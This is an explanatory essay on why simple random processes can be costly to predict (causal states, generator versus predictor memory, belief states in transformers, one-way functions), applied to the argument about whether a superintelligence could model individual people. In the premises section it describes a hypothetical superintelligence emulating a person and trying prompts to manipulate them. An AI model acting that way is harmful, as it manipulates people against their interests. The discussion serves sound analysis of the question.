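# Why simple processes can be hard to predict, and whether this limits how well a superintelligence could model individual people

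## Generating, predicting and the argument about superintelligence

Some random processes are easy to run but hard to predict. Working out what will probably come next in a string of coin flips, words or movements, given the earlier part, can take far more memory or computation than producing the string. Physicists and mathematicians have studied this difference for more than three decades, mostly in small artificial processes. Some writers on advanced AI have since used it, or related ideas about chaos and noise, to argue that even a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) could not forecast or steer a particular person very closely.

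*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) introduces the difference between generating and predicting with a fox chasing a mouse. The fox has to predict the mouse's path to catch it, so the mouse survives by running a path that is hard to predict. The mouse presumably has the smaller brain, yet foxes have not wiped mice out. Perhaps the mouse has the easier job. It has to produce only one path, turning left or right depending on its internal state and some chance, and it never has to work out what that state is. The fox sees only the turns, so it has to infer the mouse's state from them to predict the next turn, and it has to be ready for any path the mouse might have taken. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, a short online post named for the researcher Nora Ammann, uses a hare instead of a mouse and concludes that the fox needs the larger brain.

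### The basic terms

A generator is any mechanism that produces the output of a process with the right probabilities. Any fair coin can serve as a generator for another fair coin, and their flips need not match. A predictor uses the past output to give the probabilities of the future output. Ruebeck and colleagues require these probabilities to be exactly right for stretches of future output of any length. Such a predictor can also generate the process by drawing each new symbol at random from its own forecast. The smallest generator therefore never needs more memory than the smallest predictor, and it may need much less.

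The saving comes from hidden states. Suppose someone behind a screen has two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. They flip one and call out the result, and after each flip there is a one in ten chance that they switch coins. The coin in use is the hidden state, because it affects the output but the listener cannot see it. This set-up is a hidden Markov model, a model whose unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. To run it, the person only has to remember which coin they are using.

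The listener has to keep track of more than the person with the coins does. Before the first call the two coins are equally likely, so the chance of heads is 75%. A call of "heads" raises the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds. Allowing for a possible switch lowers that to 63%, which makes the forecast for the next flip 82% heads. A second "heads" raises the forecast to 86%. A "tails" shows that the coin was fair, and the forecast drops to 55%. From flip to flip, the listener maintains a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything heard so far. The belief state takes a new value with every further "heads" in a run, whereas the person with the coins is always in one of two states.

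Three quantities from information theory measure how much there is to predict. The first, entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. If the outcomes of a random variable X have probabilities p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. For example, a "sticky" coin repeats its previous result with probability 90%. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, so someone who missed the last flip has one bit of uncertainty about the next one. Seeing the last flip reduces this to 0.47 bits.

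Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which here is 0.53 bits. That is how much one flip reveals about the next. The mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of a process is called the predictable information. It is the amount by which knowing the past can reduce uncertainty about the future. For the sticky coin this is again 0.53 bits, because the flips before the last one add nothing. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) states that, in general, the predictable information is at most the information needed to produce the future, which is at most the information needed to predict it.

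### What a perfect forecast looks like

In this literature, a prediction is a set of probabilities rather than a statement of what will happen, as in ordinary speech, so it has to be scored differently. One common method is the log score, which takes the logarithm of the probability q that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Written as a penalty in bits, it is −log₂ q.

The sticky coin repeats nine times out of ten. A forecaster who always gives a 90% chance of a repeat loses 0.15 bits when the coin repeats and 3.32 bits when it does not, for an average of 0.47. One who always says 50% loses 1 bit every time. One who always says 99% loses almost nothing when the coin repeats but 6.64 bits when it does not, for an average of 0.68. Overconfidence therefore gives the 99% forecaster a higher average loss than the 90% forecaster, even though both always predict a repeat.

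No forecaster who sees only the past flips can average less than 0.47 bits per flip on this coin, because that is its conditional entropy. The 90% forecast is therefore the best possible, but the less likely side still comes up about once in every ten flips. Similarly, a system could have the best possible model of a person, given what it has seen, and still not know what they will do on Tuesday, so a wrong guess doesn't prove that the model is bad.

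### Four limits on a predictor

Four different things can stand between a predictor and the outcome, and discussions of superintelligence often run them together.

One limit on prediction is noise in the process itself. Even a person who could see behind the screen would have only an even chance of guessing the next toss whenever the fair coin was in use. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates this "aleatoric" error, from inherent randomness, from "epistemic" error, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which better research could in principle remove. The paper also stresses that nobody can say for certain how predictable an open, changing system is. This is partly because the line between the two kinds of error depends on the observer. A coin toss is noise to a listener behind a screen, but perhaps not to someone with a high-speed camera.

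Limited memory is a separate obstacle to prediction. Suppose a listener knows exactly how the two-coin game works but can remember only the latest call. After any "heads", this listener's best estimate is 82%, while someone who had kept count through a long run of heads would have reached 91%. The coins are no more random for the first listener, who just can't remember what the earlier calls revealed.

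A predictor can also have all the information it needs and be unable to work through it. One of the replies to *The Ammann Hypothesis* quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. Such a page is easy to write, since the writer only has to choose two primes, such as 89 and 97, multiply them, and put down 8,633, 89, 97. A reader who wants to predict the second number from the first has to factor 8,633. That takes a minute or so with primes this small, but with large enough primes, no known method on an ordinary computer will finish in any useful time. If the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines the numbers that follow, so their conditional entropy is zero and the difficulty is entirely computational.

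The last limit is data. Seven heads in ten flips favour a coin that lands heads 70% of the time over a fair coin by only a little more than two to one, and thinking longer about those ten flips won't improve the odds. Seven hundred heads in a thousand would leave almost no doubt about which coin it was. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) makes this point about AI models that learn from internet text. Many hypotheses about human psychology fit the same text, which is noisy and has many authors. Even perfect Bayesian inference could leave probability spread widely across them. The post contrasts this with experiments, where a scientist controls the other variables and can rule hypotheses out.

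Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, sorts the limits on human ability in a similar way. Some are computational, as in chess, some are intrinsic, as in writing, and some come from a lack of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess, which would give a superintelligence less room to outperform people than computers had in chess.

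More hardware can ease the limits of memory and computation. Only more observation, or the chance to experiment, helps with a shortage of data, and nothing helps with true noise. Which of these limits matter therefore depends on what "superintelligence" means. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Heninger and Johnson use the word for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large memory and computing power, that still has to obey the laws of physics. A merely large memory requirement is no obstacle for such a system, but it might be for one that runs in a real data centre and has to model millions of people.

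### The argument in five premises

The argument about individual people runs as follows.

1. Some simple generators are costly to predict.
2. Human behaviour is a process of this kind.
3. A superintelligence would see only a limited sample of any one person's behaviour.
4. The forecasts that matter need the level of detail at which the cost bites.
5. Manipulating someone requires such forecasts.

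Therefore there is a bound on how well a superintelligence could forecast and manipulate individual people.

Premise 1 is mathematical, and it has the longest literature behind it. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) opens with a strong version of it, that even a generator with a finite number of states can produce a process whose best predictor has to track infinitely many features. Ruebeck and colleagues show that in a small example, the sticky coin, the smallest generator needs less memory than the smallest predictor.

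Premise 2 extends the argument to human beings. This is an empirical claim about brains and behaviour that mathematics alone cannot establish. *The Ammann Hypothesis* touches on this claim by suggesting that a brain that needs substantial resources to predict its own actions might call the remaining uncertainty free will. Heninger and Johnson rely on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

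Premise 3 holds that a system will not be able to read a person's hidden state directly, which would leave it much less to infer. It will have to rely on traces such as messages, purchases and some hours of conversation. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* raises the worry that even a vast body of text may leave the psychology of people in general underdetermined, and there is far less text about any one person.

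Premise 4 is about the level of detail in a forecast, since a process can be predictable at one level and unpredictable at another. A simple model can forecast that a commuter will catch the usual train tomorrow, but it is much harder to forecast which sentence, said at which moment, would make the same commuter quit their job. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that it may still be possible to predict the statistics of a particular brain's behavior where chaos rules out predicting exactly what it will do. The argument works only if the important forecasts are fine-grained.

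Premise 5 links prediction to power. AI Impacts describes one way a superintelligence might use prediction to influence a person. It could emulate the person, try various prompts on the emulation, and use whichever has the preferred effect. This would not work if the person could not be emulated. Heninger and Johnson say more loosely that a system that cannot predict someone's responses will find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control over them". Other writers doubt superhuman persuasion for reasons that have little to do with prediction, such as a low upper limit on persuasive skill.

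No canonical paper states the whole argument, and the five premises are a reconstruction from these parts. The AI Impacts page comes closest, but it argues from chaos, where the obstacle to prediction is that the starting point can never be measured precisely enough. The gap between generating and predicting does not depend on imprecise measurement. The listener in the two-coin game knows every probability exactly and still has the harder task. A person could therefore accept either argument and reject the other.

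The conclusion also has weaker and stronger readings. The weakest is that a superintelligence would make some mistakes about people, which hardly anyone denies. The strong reading is that it could model people only about as well as a perceptive friend or a skilled con artist already can. Narayanan and Kapoor hold something like the strong reading, though they argue from noise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of their work, quotes their view that many areas have a high "irreducible error" and that humans already perform close to that limit. It also quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The critique replies that humans cannot tell how random the world is. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* leaves open whether AI forecasters of world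 events, which have come close to the best humans, will level off around there or go far beyond them.

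## How much memory it takes to generate and to predict a process

To forecast the sticky coin, a predictor needs only the last flip. Two histories that both end in heads lead to the same forecast, however much they differ earlier on. Grouping all the possible pasts of a process by the forecast they lead to gives the smallest exact predictor for that process.

### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

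The possible pasts of a process can be grouped into classes called causal states. Two pasts are in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures, including long sequences of symbols as well as the next symbol. A predictor that stores only the causal state can forecast as well as one that stores the whole past. A fair coin has one causal state, because its past makes no difference. A traffic light that steps through red, green and amber in a fixed order has three. The sticky coin has two, one for each face the last flip could have shown.

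The old causal state and the new symbol are always enough to find the new causal state, so details the predictor drops now won't be needed later. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), a set of online notes on the construction, gives a short proof. Suppose two pasts u and v are in the same class, and the symbol a comes next in both cases. For any later event F, the probability of "a, then F" is the same after u as after v, and so is the probability of a alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of F once a has occurred, so this is also the same in both cases. The longer pasts ua and va therefore share a class.

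The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's epsilon-machine. No exact predictor can be smaller, because merging two causal states would give the same forecast for pasts that need different ones. The average memory of the epsilon-machine is the statistical complexity, C_mu. If the process spends a share π(s) of its time in causal state s, then C_mu = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s). C_mu is 1 bit for the sticky coin and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the traffic light.

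According to the same notes, the idea was invented independently at least six times, first by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young published the version described here in 1989 and chose the word "causal", which they used loosely. The classes sort pasts by what usually follows them, which may differ from what would follow if someone intervened. An extended version sorts joint histories of inputs and outputs by how the system would respond to each further input, which is closer to what a manipulator would want.

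C_mu also assumes that the predictor already knows the rules of the process and only needs to track its current state, so it doesn't measure how much data it would take to learn those rules. The notes leave open whether processes with a high C_mu are harder to learn, and suggest that in general they are not. For example, if only two complicated processes are possible, and one is certain to produce an output that the other never does, an observer can tell which process it is by waiting to see whether that output appears.

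### Why a generator can need less

An epsilon-machine is unifilar, meaning that its current state and the symbol it emits together determine its next state. A generator doesn't have to be unifilar. It may emit a 0 and then either stay in the same state or move to another, so an observer who knew its state before the 0 might not know it afterwards. A generator's memory is the entropy of its hidden states, and the generative complexity of a process, C_g, is the smallest memory of any hidden Markov model that generates it.

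Löhr and Ay (2009), in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, derive the ordering E ≤ C_g ≤ C_mu, where E is the predictable information. The first inequality holds because a generator's past output is linked to its future output only through its current hidden state, so that state must hold at least E bits. The second is the familiar point that an exact predictor can also be used as a generator.

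The gap between E and C_g is memory that the generator needs to run but that carries no information from the visible past to the visible future. The gap between C_g and C_mu is the extra memory a predictor needs because it can use only the visible past. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* calls the full difference between E and C_mu the "crypticity" of a process. It equals the uncertainty about the present causal state that would remain after seeing the entire future.

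### A coin that is almost fair

Suppose a sticky coin repeats its last face with probability 0.55. Knowing the last flip lowers the uncertainty about the next one only from 1 bit to 0.993 bits, so E is about 0.007 bits. The coin still has two causal states, since the chance of heads is 55% after heads and 45% after tails. The states are equally common, so C_mu is 1 bit.

A generator can use less memory by tossing a fair coin nine times out of ten and copying the previous face one time in ten. The chance of a repeat is still 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. Right after each flip, the generator decides at random whether the next flip will be a copy. If it won't be, the generator can forget the face immediately. So it has nothing to remember 90% of the time, and has to remember "heads next" 5% of the time and "tails next" 5% of the time. The entropy of these three states is about 0.57 bits. Löhr and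 Ay proposed this generator. A listener can't save memory in the same way, because they don't see these random decisions and have to remember every face in case the next flip copies it.

Ruebeck and colleagues found the smallest generator, which is smaller than this one. It has two hidden states, one common and one rare. In the common state the coin lands heads 55% of the time, and in the rare state it always lands tails. After heads, the generator always goes to the common state. After tails, it goes to the rare state with probability 2/11 and to the common state with probability 9/11. The chance of heads is therefore 9/11 × 55% = 45% after tails and 55% after heads, exactly as for the original coin. Half of all flips are tails, so the generator is in the rare state 1/2 × 2/11 = 1/11 of the time and in the common state 10/11 of the time. C_g is the entropy of these two probabilities, about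 0.44 bits.

Ruebeck and colleagues also found that the gap between the memory needed to generate a process and the memory needed to predict it is largest when each step is nearly independent of the one before. The same two-state design works for other sticky coins, with the following results in bits.

| Chance of a repeat | Predictable information (E) | Two-state generator | Smallest exact predictor (C_mu) |
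|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the coin gets closer to fair, the generator needs less memory, but the predictor must still store the last face to predict exactly. The two causal states merge only when the coin is perfectly fair, at which point C_mu drops from 1 to 0.

These savings are averages across many coins. With good compression, someone running a thousand such coins at once could store their hidden states in about 440 bits, while a predictor of all thousand would need 1,000. For a single coin, the generator and the predictor each need a memory with two states. The gap is also widest where memory improves the forecast least. On the 0.55 coin, a forecaster who remembers nothing and always says 50% loses only 0.007 bits per flip compared with the best possible forecast.

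### A source with infinitely many causal states

The predictor's disadvantage can look much larger when the output hides the generator's state. In *The Ammann Hypothesis*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gives the example of a source with two states, A and B. At each step, it either stays in its current state or moves to the other, each with probability 1/2. It emits a 1 when it moves from B to A, and a 0 otherwise. It spends half its time in each state, so it needs 1 bit of memory.

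After seeing a 1, the observer knows that the source is in A. Suppose n zeros follow. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there. These n + 1 paths are equally likely, and n of them end in B, so the probability that the source is in B is n/(n + 1). The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is half of that. This forecast starts at 0 just after a 1, rises to 25% after one zero and 33% after two, and approaches 50% as the run of zeros continues. The forecast is different for every n, so each value of n is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many.

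The average memory is still small because long runs of zeros are rare. The chance that a run reaches at least n zeros is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, by the same count of paths. These chances add up to 4, so the count is exactly n for a fraction (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² of the time. This is 25% for both n = 0 and n = 1, and 19% for n = 2. The count is 10 or more only 0.6% of the time. The entropy of this distribution is C_mu, which is about 2.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-state generator and about 0.15 bits of predictable information.

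One commenter on *The Ammann Hypothesis* objected that the example is a poor choice, because a perfect predictor only has to count the zeros since the last 1, and the memory a counter needs grows with the logarithm of the count. The commenter estimated that, given known physics, a practical predictor would never need more than about 500 bits. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the infinity arises only for predictors built as hidden Markov models. For other predictors, he said, the commenter's argument still leaves a finite gap between the memory needed to generate the process and the memory needed to predict it.

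Both points are correct, and a predictor that accepts small errors needs even less memory than the commenter allowed. A two-bit counter that stops at 3 loses only about 0.0006 bits per symbol compared with the perfect forecast, which itself leaves an average uncertainty of 0.68 bits per symbol. In this example, the number of causal states is a poor guide to how hard prediction is.

### When no symbol reveals the state

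That source is easy to follow because every 1 lets the observer disregard all earlier outputs. Löhr and Ay give another source, with states 0 and 1, in which this never happens. In one version, 80% of the time the source emits the label of its current state and stays there. The other 20% of the time, it emits the opposite label and then stays or switches states with equal probability.

An observer who starts out considering the two states equally likely will put the probability of state 1 at 90% after seeing a 1 and at 10% after seeing a 0. Two symbols lead to four possible beliefs: about 1% after 00, 35% after 10, 65% after 01, and 99% after 11. Three symbols lead to eight. Different pasts always lead to different beliefs, so the whole past could be worked out from the exact belief. An exact predictor of this source therefore has to keep all the information in the past, and C_mu is infinite.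 Yet this memory contains at most 1 bit of information about the future, because E cannot exceed the 1 bit that the generator stores.

The same calculation works for any hidden Markov model. Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

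η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The top multiplies the old belief by the table, and the bottom rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The statistician David Blackwell encountered the consequences in 1957, when he studied how to calculate the randomness of such processes. Jurgens and Crutchfield credit him with showing that even apparently simple ones require an uncountable set of beliefs, meaning too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. They regard this as the typical case for hidden Markov models and finite sets of causal states as the exception. In a follow-up, *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021), they describe the difference as a balance between new information and forgetting. With finitely many causal states, the best predictor can discard old information as fast as the process produces new information, so its memory stays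 level. If it has to discard information more slowly, its memory must keep growing for its predictions to stay exact.

C_mu is infinite for all of these processes, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore measure how fast the memory grows as the predictor becomes more precise. A predictor that rounds its belief to cells of width ε needs roughly d_mu × log₂(1/ε) bits of memory for small ε, where d_mu is the statistical complexity dimension. Each halving of the cell width adds about d_mu bits.

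In one example, an observer's beliefs about a two-state source form the Cantor set, which is what remains of a line after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. In this example, each halving adds at most about 0.63 bits. For a source with N hidden states, d_mu is at most N − 1, because the N probabilities must add up to 1, so only N − 1 of them can vary independently.

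### What an approximate forecast costs

Forecasts don't need infinitely precise probabilities to be useful, and accepting a slightly worse forecast limits the memory required. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, derived upper limits on this memory for two methods. One rounds off the belief state, as above, and the other stores only the last L symbols. With both methods, memory grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each halving of the lost information requires a roughly fixed number of extra bits. They argue that rounding off the belief state is usually better. Storing recent symbols can work badly when a process has long-lasting correlations, because each further symbol then adds very little information.

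Even the window has a useful guarantee. Let h(L) be the average log-score penalty of the best forecast from the last L symbols, and h the penalty of the best forecast from the entire past. Marzen and Crutchfield write the predictable information as a sum,

E = [h(0) − h] + [h(1) − h] + [h(2) − h] + …

These terms are never negative and never increase as the window grows, so the term for a window of L symbols is at most E/(L + 1). A source with two hidden states has an E of at most 1 bit, so a predictor that stores the last 99 symbols comes within 0.01 bits per symbol of the best possible predictor, even if the best possible predictor would need infinite memory.

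A limited sample also reduces how much memory is useful. With T observations, the error in estimating how well a model predicts shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so the data cannot justify a model that makes finer distinctions than this. For sources with uncountably many causal states, Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that the memory the data can justify grows no faster than the logarithm of T. When they applied a Bayesian method to simulated data from the A-and-B source, the number of causal states it inferred grew in proportion to log T, although the true number is infinite. An observer who has seen little of a process will often be limited more by data than by memory.

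### Where the gap becomes severe

All the sources so far have two or three hidden states, and the memory figures for them are tiny. Prediction can take much more memory when the hidden state has many parts. A generator with k hidden on-off switches stores k bits, but the switches have 2ᵏ possible arrangements, and an exact Bayesian predictor may have to keep a probability for each. With 20 switches, that is about a million probabilities, which any laptop can handle. With 300 switches, whose settings fit in less than 40 bytes, it is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no hardware could store them all.

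A predictor could avoid the list by storing the raw past, which takes only one bit per symbol if the symbols are zeros and ones. By the guarantee above, 30,000 symbols would bring it within 0.01 bits per symbol of the best forecast for a source with 300 hidden bits. But calculating a forecast directly from those symbols would mean going through the same enormous number of arrangements. The obstacle would then be computation rather than storage, and some sources, such as pseudorandom generators, may have no feasible shortcut.

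Many sources allow shortcuts. In the simplest case, the output occasionally reveals the hidden state, and the predictor can then discard most of the arrangements. Another shortcut works for sources made of separate parts. If each of the 300 switches affects only its own portion of the output, the predictor can keep one probability per switch, 300 in all. For N parts with m hidden states each, a joint belief has to cover mᴺ combinations, whereas separate beliefs need only about N × m numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate beliefs lose nothing as long as the parts are conditionally independent, which means that seeing a symbol never gives the observer a reason to link the state of one part to the state of another.

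This condition is easy to break. Suppose there are two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a symbol shows only that they match. Each switch is still on with probability 50%, but the observer now knows that either both are on or both are off, which two separate probabilities cannot record. With hundreds of switches and many overlapping clues, a predictor must either track the links between switches or lose some accuracy, and how much it loses depends on the source.

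Löhr and Ay propose a weaker standard for prediction, in which the predictor only has to sample a future with the right probabilities given the past. It can do this by storing a single hidden state, drawn at random from the belief state, and running the generator from there. Such a predictor never needs more memory than the generator. However, it has to process the past to draw the state from the correct belief. Each draw also gives only one possible future, so estimating the chance of an event takes many draws.

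Engineers use a practical version of this idea, the particle filter, to track aircraft and robots. It keeps, say, a few thousand guesses at the hidden state, randomly simulates each one a step forward, and replaces the guesses that fit the latest observations badly with copies of those that fit well. This works when a few thousand guesses are enough for some to be close to the true state. If a guess has to get hundreds of interacting bits right at once, probably none will be close.

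### Belief states in transformers

These results describe an ideal predictor, but researchers have also looked for belief states in real ones. Most of this work is on transformers, neural networks that learn by predicting the next symbol in a sequence and that underlie today's large language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the symbols produced by hidden Markov models, without showing them the hidden states. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. A linear formula could recover the belief state from these numbers, even when the possible belief states formed a fractal.

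The match is not always exact. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate steps inside a transformer form fractals closely related to, but distinct from, those of an optimal predictor. They attribute the difference to the architecture's restrictions on how a transformer can update its beliefs.

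The 2026 experiments on separate parts bear most directly on the 2ᵏ problem. Shai and colleagues combined five small hidden processes into one stream of symbols, and nothing in the data showed that there were five. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, although some of the networks had room for the full joint belief.

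The researchers then replaced a share of the symbols with random ones, which links the beliefs about the parts and makes separate beliefs inaccurate. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. Only later did they expand to recover the lost accuracy, and when the share of random symbols was small they stayed near 10. So these networks began with the cheap approximation and paid for more detail only when it improved their forecasts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the result to two processes that influence each other. A linear formula recovered the beliefs about both of them almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. (R² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect match.)

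Text is messier than these artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested a model on natural-looking text whose wording depended on a hidden variable with eight possible states. The model tracked a noisier version of the optimal observer's belief. Its R² was about 0.08 higher than that of a comparison model that had seen the eight states equally often but had no chance to learn how one state leads to the next.

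Large language models can do something similar without any training on the process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the experiment. The R² for recovering the belief state from the best layer ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the belief state inside a language model with a different one, the model's forecasts shifted to match, while inserting an unrelated belief state had no such effect. This is evidence that the models use the belief state to make their forecasts.

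The models' forecasts were less impressive than their internal beliefs. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a predictor that knows the true process but remembers only the last 4 to 11 symbols. The researchers chose low-entropy processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not carry over to sources with large, complex hidden states. Although each process used only two or three different symbols, the models had to read 5,000 to 10,000 symbols before their forecasts stopped improving.

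## When prediction is computationally hard

Checking all 2³⁰⁰ arrangements of hidden switches is infeasible, but a cleverer method might make this unnecessary. Cryptographers have to rule out such shortcuts as well, because a single one would make a code useless. They have designed short, fast rules whose output, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can predict better than guessing would.

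### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Yudkowsky's example, multiplying two large primes, appears to be one. More exactly, a function f is one-way if a fast algorithm can calculate f(x), but no fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same result. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. A chance is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

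A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. The generator is deterministic, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the whole string. Without the seed, no fast algorithm can tell the string from real coin flips. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator has this property exactly when no fast algorithm can use the earlier bits to guess the next one with a probability noticeably above one half.

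Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a generator in 1986 that is simple enough to run by hand. It uses a number N, the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The generator starts with a secret seed, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. It outputs a 1 if this remainder is odd and a 0 if it is even, then squares the remainder and repeats. With N = 11 × 23 = 253 and a seed of 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71 and 234, so the output begins 11001010.

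The current remainder is the hidden state. An observer who knows N and the rule, but not the seed, can try every possible starting remainder. Only 9 gives an output that begins 110010, so after six bits the observer can predict all the rest with certainty. If N has 600 digits, a computer can still produce each bit in well under a thousandth of a second, but there are far too many remainders to try. Later proofs showed that anyone with a fast way to guess the next bit noticeably better than chance could use it to factor N.

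Enough past output therefore determines the future output, so the conditional entropy falls to zero. The memory measures don't reflect the difficulty either. A predictor that has worked out the current remainder stores exactly what the generator stores, so C_mu is no larger than C_g. All of the difficulty is in computing that remainder from the past output.

### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. The converse is easier to prove, since a pseudorandom generator is itself a one-way function from seeds to outputs. Pseudorandom generators therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

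Whether one-way functions exist also depends on P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Checking a proposed input to a function that is easy to compute takes only one run of the function, so if P equalled NP, a computer could reverse every such function quickly and none would be one-way. But a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. It would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse for almost all random inputs.

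P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. The existence of one-way functions is therefore also unproved, and known methods are far from sufficient to prove it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the size of the input.

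Several related conjectures were disproved in 2026. The most prominent was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, in proportion to n log log n/√(log n).

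This does little to weaken pseudorandom generators. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest tour, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. The same is usually true of pseudorandom generators. The translation needs roughly one variable for each elementary step of the calculation, and there are normally far more steps than bits in the seed, so trying every seed would be quicker. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues add in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, which rules out algorithms whose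 exponent grows only as fast as n⁰·⁹⁹, or any other power of n below 1.

The refutations do make failed attempts to find a fast algorithm weaker evidence that none exists. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch, includes a note he had written two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. One was the 3SUM conjecture, that no algorithm can check whether three of n given integers add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. Gasarch believed it mainly because many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed. The 3SUM conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted within weeks of each other. Failed attacks are also most of the evidence for one-way functions, although more people have tried to break codes, and with stronger incentives.

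Another 2026 result points towards hardness. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n (Fortnow, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*). That makes it more credible that mathematicians can prove problems hard, but it doesn't provide a one-way function. Fortnow still expects no proof about P versus NP in his lifetime, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

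Breaking a particular code would rule out only the functions the break applies to, and pseudorandom generators remain possible as long as any one-way function exists. Basu and Sabin reported on 28 November that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI companies had privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current systems, and that the US National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades. In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson says he takes rumours of more dangerous unpublished breaks seriously, but has no specific information about them.

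### Learning an unknown rule

The observer of the squaring generator knows the rule but has to infer the state. An observer who knew both could simply run the generator to predict its output. An observer who sees only the output also has to learn the rule, which can be hard even when the state would be easy to follow.

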